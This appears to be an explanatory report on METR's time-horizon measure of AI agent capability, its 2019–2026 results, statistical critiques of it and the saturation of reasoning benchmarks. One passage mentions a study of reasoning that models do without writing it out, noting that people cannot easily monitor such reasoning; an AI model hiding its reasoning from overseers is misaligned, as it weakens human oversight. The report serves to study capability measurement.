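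Some tasks belong to a family of close variants, such as making a small crossword and making a slightly larger one. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 variants count as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR adapted this approach from the statistics of exams. Exam designers usually infer how hard a question is from how many people get it right. METR instead sets each task's difficulty beforehand, based on how long the task takes humans. An AI's result is therefore measured in minutes or hours and doesn't depend on which other AIs METR has tested.

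### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and that they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

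An AI's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, three attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks at least once, but GPT-5 solved only about two-thirds, even with all of METR's attempts.

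The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer or someone who has just joined a company. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix real problems in METR's own code. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with those predicted from the contractors' times, but lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR tried this on only a handful of problems, but if the ratio holds more widely, a two-hour horizon corresponds to roughly 7 to 24 minutes of work by a person who knows the project.

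Contractors new to the project struggled because they often didn't know its tools, while the AI agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. One problem required only simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents failed it in all of about 30 attempts.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon would not necessarily be able to do every job that people do in a working day. Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, and Kwa reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Most jobs also involve other people and unclear goals. The original study scored its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources and irreversible mistakes. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point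 lowered an agent's success rate by about eight percentage points, although agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks.

People also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon to an AI. Kwa noted that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require about 300 varied and almost error-free tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

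### Why forecasters adopted it

Rein described the aim as finding a y-axis for AI progress. A single ordinary benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress for many years. Researchers could say that the tests of 2025 were much harder than those of 2017, but they had no common unit for the difference. The time people take to complete a task provides that unit. On METR's scale, GPT-2 has a horizon of about two seconds, and current systems have horizons of many hours.

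Time is not obviously the right measure of difficulty. Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so about as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers, though the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wanted to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires. AI could already solve olympiad maths problems that very few people can, yet it often failed at ordinary jobs with many steps. He thought the time people take might come closer to measuring this missing ability, but called the question open. He also admitted that some of METR's long tasks, such as breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, depend more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

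That answer is reasonable for comparing AI agents, since models already have so much knowledge. It also means the horizon measures something narrower than intelligence in general.

A time horizon also lets forecasters name a target in units that people understand. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often start to produce value after about that long. Errors in the horizon itself affect a forecast much less than errors in the doubling time. METR calculated that if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would move by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and each had taken around seven months.

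In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who worked at METR by then, called human time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive, and she used METR's trend for her own forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, whose timelines model extrapolates the same trend, described METR's test as the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI.

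The unit becomes less clear at the lengths that matter most to these forecasters. Projects that take months usually involve colleagues and a manager, but the tasks in the 2025 study and the January 2026 suite are self-contained. Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. He wrote that there was no right answer, because none of METR's tasks then involved a conversation with a person.

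## Timed-task tests: the results from 2019 to 2026

Between early 2019 and early 2026, the 50% time horizon of the best AI that METR had measured rose from about two seconds to about twelve hours. Growth was roughly exponential throughout, and faster after 2023. These measurements cover only well-specified tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score.

The table gives eight of the systems. The Claude models come from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. METR published the figures for 2023 to 2025 in January 2026. The first two rows come from its original task suite. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Only the last row includes it, so the 2025 rows are slightly high. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, fell to about 4.9 hours after the correction.

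| AI system | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
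| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The task horizon doubled a little over 14 times in the 84 months from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, or once every 5.8 months. Each doubling took about 7.3 months up to GPT-4 and about 4.6 months after it.

The intervals show how much a horizon might have changed if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, but METR gave both models the same tasks, so it can rank them with more confidence than the overlap suggests.

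### Seven months per doubling

When METR published its method in March 2025, its main result was that the horizon of the best available AI had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To calculate the doubling time, METR takes each model that set a record when it came out, plots the logarithm of its horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

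A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential curve. METR also tried a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a definite date. Both fitted much worse. METR didn't think it could usefully fit an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of levelling off. Without such a sign, a tiny change in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

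METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only about six models to go on. By August 2025, when there were more, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Earlier in the year he had seen reasonably good arguments for a much bigger jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon at that point was 2 hours 17 minutes.

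### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite to create Time Horizon 1.1, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
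| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row hardly changed, partly because METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them. (METR still describes 196 days as seven months, though it is nearer six and a half.) However, the trend within that period became less even. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower values in 2023 and higher ones in 2025 make growth between those years look faster.

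The two suites give quite different doubling times even for the same pair of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about five and a half months apart, and the doubling time between them is about four months on the original suite and about three on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall.

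The new tasks therefore account for some of the acceleration, but not all of it, since the original suite also shows faster growth in later years. The 89-day figure is less reliable than the 131-day one because a trend line that starts in 2024 begins at the end of a flat stretch and includes the whole jump that followed, which makes it steep. In METR's measurements, the best horizon barely moved for a year after GPT-4 and was still about five minutes when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. It then rose twelvefold in nine months.

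METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered OpenAI o3's from 94 to 78. Most of the differences on individual tasks looked like chance, although o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. Differences of this size are small compared with the growth in horizons since GPT-4, which is about 200-fold, but they could easily reverse the order of two models released within a few months of each other.

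### How METR ran out of hard tasks

A test can measure an AI's 50% horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the AI fails. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours and few longer than eight. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

Opus 4.6 came out that month, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then reduced this to 11 hours 59 minutes on 3 March after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. The program had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

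The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound is more than twelve times the lower bound. For the earlier models in the table, the ratio was between three and about four and a half.

The interval widened so much because of how METR calculates it. METR draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to the result and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. When a model fails few tasks, some draws leave out most of its failures. With so few failures to lower the curve at long durations, it may cross 50% at 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

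A few tasks could also change the central estimate substantially. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that anyone can read online. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. On one of these problems, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in other tests. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

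It was still possible to tell that Opus 4.6 was an advance. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours, a little above the just under 20 hours that the long-run trend implied. By early March she thought her prediction was much too low. She didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, but she found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

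Horizons are much shorter when an AI must succeed four times out of five. METR's February figure for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon at the time. The gap in the original study was four- to sixfold. The 80% horizon has still grown quickly from GPT-4's 37 seconds, doubling about every five months, and METR regards the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. But the 80% horizon reached one hour in early 2026, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached one hour at 50%.

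On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It had not published horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

A month later METR couldn't set an upper limit at all. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find that limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research problem. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

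METR said these results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and that a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. That is weaker than a measurement, because results on tasks too easy to show how capable a model is can rule out a slowdown but not a jump well above the trend.

### The November 2026 update

METR added the longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement.

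The doubling time in the update is about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. That is between the two faster doubling times from January, which were 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time in METR's original plot was seven months. Newsroom America reports it as four months, which is close to the doubling time since 2023.

If Opus 4.6 really had a twelve-hour horizon in February 2026, and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model on trend in November 2026 would have a horizon of nearly 70 hours. That is more than twice the length of the longest task in the old suite.

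Longer tasks take a lot of human work to time. If three contractors each finished a 100-hour task, they would work 300 hours, more than a tenth of all the human time that went into the original study. As late as January, METR was still relying on researchers' estimates for most of its longest tasks.

METR compared researchers' estimates of task length with how long people later took to finish the same tasks in timed attempts. It concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A single timed attempt is not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of about three, although averaging several attempts helps. The comparison can only include tasks that people managed to finish, so estimates for projects lasting weeks could well be worse.

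A fourfold error equals two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the latest rate. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but researchers probably overestimate the longest tasks overall, because when guesses are noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high. As a rough check, METR treated every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours long, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

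An error shared by every horizon would not change the doubling time, but a mistake about the longest tasks would, because it affects only the newest models. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If the latest horizon is twice as long as it should be, there were only 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, which is still well below seven months. So the finding that growth has been faster since 2023 would still hold after a fairly serious mistake about the longest tasks, but an exact figure such as 3.6 months might not.

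### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across nine benchmarks to see whether the pattern held beyond its own tasks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

For the arrival premise, the rate at which horizons grow in each field matters more than their present level. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and operating a computer by sight, for example, is only 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for computer use grow at the same rate as software horizons, they are about two years behind at 131 days per doubling, or at most three and a half years behind at 196 days. A field with slower growth would fall further behind each year.

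In June 2026, researchers used 43 benchmarks from various fields to estimate how long a task models can complete when they can't write out their reasoning. These horizons double more slowly than METR's. The researchers were mainly interested in safety, because people can't easily monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The slower growth suggests that part of the rise in METR's horizons comes from models making better use of written reasoning, rather than from working out more before they write anything.

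## Statistical re-analysis: how far the time-horizon data can be trusted

The time-horizon data support the claim that horizons double every few months (the slope of the trend) much better than the claim that the best AI of early 2026 had a twelve-hour horizon (the level). Critics often treat doubts about the two as one complaint, but an error shared by every horizon affects only the level. Forecasts about this decade depend mostly on the slope, while a manager deciding what to hand over to an AI today needs to know the level.

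### Twelve hours, or five

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry tested how much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changes under other reasonable modelling choices. His oddest result was that the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine when he altered the data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability. To fit them, the program flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

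Barry also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Across the reasonable ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every AI the same slope and put Opus 4.6 at just over eight hours.

Errors in the human times probably inflate the horizon estimate too. Barry added noise to those times, which raised the horizon, and then extrapolated backwards to guess what it would be with no noise. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes using only the private tasks, which is at the bottom of the published interval. He warned readers not to rely on these numbers, since the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. He thought the choice of tasks mattered more than any of this.

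In METR's January note, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

### Why the slope survives

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, drops that assumption and carries the uncertainty through to the final trend. This widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. But the doubling time itself changes by less than 10% in every variation.

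ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for shorter tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show. This bias, like errors in METR's estimates for its longest tasks, would affect the slope of the trend as well as its level.

The definition of a horizon can also change the slope of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, defines it as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. On that definition, horizons double every 1.9 months instead of 6.8. This faster rate seems a poor basis for a forecast. The contractors often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and when the human and AI reliability curves run close together, a small error in either can greatly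 change the task length at which they cross.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Nathan Witkin thinks the slope is unreliable too. His *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

Some of Witkin's complaints are about the tasks. They involve no other agents, rarely punish a single mistake, seldom require economising on a scarce resource, and take place in settings that change only when the AI acts. METR had listed all of these differences itself. On the messier half of its tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline, although models were improving on those tasks at a similar rate to the rest. METR's November 2026 update partly addressed the complaint by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed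 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. This result supports Witkin's view of how poorly models currently perform on such tasks, but a single measurement can't show how fast they are improving.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Most horizons barely changed when METR dropped the tasks it counted as public, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the trend. But METR counted only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public, and its check may have missed some of the tasks that concern him.

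Witkin mainly criticises the human completion times. METR recruited its HCAST contractors mostly through its employees' professional networks, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which rewards slowness, and only the fastest person on each task won the bonus for speed. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the times are inflated, perhaps greatly. Kwa accepted that top engineers would be faster, called METR's conventions judgement calls, and said that applying them consistently mattered most.

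Witkin doesn't think consistency is enough. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but could hardly save any time on the short ones. The range of task lengths would then shrink, and horizons would grow more slowly. If specialists were 5 to 18 times faster on the longest tasks, as METR's maintainers were on their own code, and no faster on tasks that take a few minutes, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would be 6.5 to 10 months instead of 4.6. Over five years, that means six to nine doublings instead of 13.

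This is a real weakness, though the example is close to a worst case, because the maintainers knew both the field and that particular code. The time people spend reading instructions also creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it inflates short tasks proportionally more than long ones and so makes the measured growth too slow.

Witkin also pointed out that METR's intervals omit uncertainty in the human times, and predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. Barry concedes the omission in a note. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals around AI horizons widened by only 14%, but that analysis covers chance variation between people, not bias from recruiting them through one network.

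Defenders of the trend also cite the similar growth that METR found on other benchmarks. In a reply to readers of Transformer, Witkin said those benchmarks share METR's faults because annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies train intensively for all the benchmarks. He is right that this makes them weaker as independent confirmation. However, shared faults in the human times explain inflated horizons more easily than they explain years of steady exponential growth. Companies training more heavily for the tests each year could explain that growth, and this possibility is harder to dismiss.

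### Fourteen tasks

In *how to game the metr plot* (2025), the LessWrong writer shash42 made a narrower criticism. During 2025, the best horizons rose from one hour to four, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but on none of the about six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Those failures helped hold its horizon down to 59 minutes. Because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a company could train a model on similar ones and gain a much longer horizon, even without meaning to.

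The post went further and suggested that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve. As evidence, shash42 recovered the same trend from each model's overall percentage score, without using data on which tasks it had solved. A METR employee replied that many different curves give the same exponential trend, and demonstrated this with a deliberately crude one. Other readers pointed out that a curve can't determine when companies release models. If the same models had been released over twice as long a period, the same scores would have produced half the growth rate. The critics were right about this, but shash42's recalculation still raises the question of what a time horizon adds to an ordinary test score.

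### An ability score measured in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, give the most careful answer to that question. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For 29% of those tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate and doesn't come from successful timed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it.

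The relationship between time and difficulty was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely more difficult. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time spent reading instructions may partly explain this flat stretch, since a 15-minute task that is half instructions may contain little more work than a 5-minute one. Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions on tasks held back from the analysis, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's generation. The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

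The statistical model also gives each AI an ability score, a single number for how well it performs on tasks of any given difficulty. The score is not in units of time, but when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). Their own corrected time horizons matched METR's less closely.

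The match arises because METR fits its straight line to an AI's results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch barely affects it. In effect, METR measures general ability on its tasks and then converts the result into minutes and hours. The measurement is sound, but the conversion is less reliable, especially for models whose horizons fall in the flat stretch. The match also counts against one sceptical explanation of the recent acceleration, that models merely moved quickly through a range where extra minutes add little difficulty. The ability scores don't depend on the conversion, yet they follow the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

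Whether a measure captures the thing people take it to measure is called construct validity. Nguyen and Fithian reduce it to five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent real work?
2. Are one number for ability and one for difficulty enough?
3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and has it been measured well?
4. Does human time predict whether an AI will succeed?
5. Does an equal increase in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

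They assume that the answers to the first three questions are yes and test only the last two, although most of Witkin's objections concern the first three. On METR's tasks, the time humans take predicts AI success well overall, but poorly for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. The link can be weak for other kinds of work, as it is for understanding videos and for office work, and it can fail even within software. Kwa noted, without knowing why, that price doesn't correlate with AI success on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid programming jobs, even though a job's price should roughly track the hours it takes.

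For forecasts, the more worrying gap is above 30 hours, where METR's old suite had no tasks. The line relating difficulty to time might stay straight there, or it might go flat again, in which case horizons could jump from a week to a month with little gain in ability. If it became steep, horizons would grow little despite real progress. METR's formula cannot detect a flat or a steep stretch.

### Rival growth curves

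In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's time-horizon data: an exponential, two that can accelerate beyond an exponential, and one that eventually levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but the date they imply for a one-month horizon varies from late 2027 to late 2028, or practically never. The exponential gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

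A METR author replied that Moss had used only recent models, and that data going back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or something slightly faster. Moss added the older models and still found little difference between the curves. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the recent growth rate but don't show whether it will continue. METR saw no levelling off, but this is only weak evidence against a distant ceiling.

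Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons, the length of task an AI can finish four times out of five, were about ten times too long because METR ignored how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR answered that its curve already reflects this variation, since it was fitted to every task and not just to typical ones. Moss withdrew the description of METR's method, but the estimates still differed. For what seems to have been Opus 4.5, Moss's figure was about five minutes and METR's was 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got results twice as high as METR's for recent systems. The tasks with guessed human times probably account for some of the gap. Overall, careful analysts using much the same data disagreed more than tenfold about 80% horizons.

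### Half-lives and reliable work

If an AI can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing that twice? The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

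chance of success = 0.5^(human time ÷ *h*)

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of *h*, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

This curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The fit was weaker at the 80% success rate, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of the third that the curve predicts. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, although its failures on easy tasks account for much of the difference. The curve fits human contractors poorly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the curve predicts about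 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall for every AI, and even faster for people, as though anyone who got through the early stages had understood the task. This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate.

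Ord may have given up the constant failure rate too soon. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, and the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a typical METR curve is compatible with within-task failure rates that fall, stay level or rise. Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate these cases. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao found no evidence of a fall for any model, and the evidence suggested a rise for the five strongest models tested on the original suite.

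A cleaner test is to vary the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with computer-generated tasks and found that a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to some critical length, after which their success rate dropped sharply. Ord's original model therefore remains a reasonable account of some long tasks, but *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains METR's data about as well without assuming a chain of steps. It treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, as in chess ratings.

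These disagreements matter little near 50% reliability but a great deal at high reliability. The table applies three curves to an AI with a twelve-hour horizon: Ord's, METR's with a typical slope (*b* = 0.6), and a Weibull curve with the shape Ord considered typical of AI agents (0.6).

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
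| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 25 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 57 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 37 seconds |

Ord quotes an even larger gap, twentyfold, between the last two curves at 99%. Hamilton could not tell from the data which of the two was better, because one fitted better for seven models and the other for another seven.

A short 99% horizon would rule out giving an AI long jobs that nobody checks, but it matters less where people can catch and repair mistakes. A reader of shash42's post compared software and science to building on to a house, where someone who improves things more often than they break them will eventually succeed. Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by one AI at one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt were independent.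 A company that knew which tasks its AI could handle might therefore rely on it for those while its 99% horizon was still short.

If the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve, horizons at high reliability grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon but reach any given length later. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by a little over two years on Ord's curve and by about three years and eight months on the Weibull curve.

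## Reasoning benchmarks: what rapid saturation shows

METR's tasks come mostly from software, so the claim that AI is improving more broadly needs other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from reasoning benchmarks, which were designed to be too hard for the AI systems of the time. By late 2026 the best systems scored close to full marks on four of the five benchmarks in this table, although on ARC-AGI-3 they did so only with a setup adapted to the model.

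| Test | Early score | Latest high score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39% (November 2023) | 96.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, released October 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 60.9% without tools, 65.0% with them (by September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |

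### What the tests ask

GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search won't turn up the answer. David Rein, who later worked on METR's time horizons, published it with colleagues in 2023. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, and skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with web access. Companies now usually report a subset called GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 96.0% on this subset and five rival or older models scored between 92.6% and 95.3%, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

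FrontierMath is a set of unpublished maths problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in that branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. On Tier 4, the research-level part, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in March 2026, and six months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

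Some of that last jump came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Before then, even a solver who made no mistakes could have lost marks on those 19. In the GPT-5 era, Epoch AI had pooled the attempts of many models and estimated that together they would never solve more than 70% of FrontierMath. Errors in the answer key probably account for part of that limit.

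Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions in subjects from chemistry to law, is the only one of the five tests that is clearly not saturated. The best score rose from 13.4% when the test was released in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 60.9% without tools, as Vellum reports, and 65.0% with them. GPT-6 Astra, which beat it on FrontierMath, scored only 57.2% with tools.

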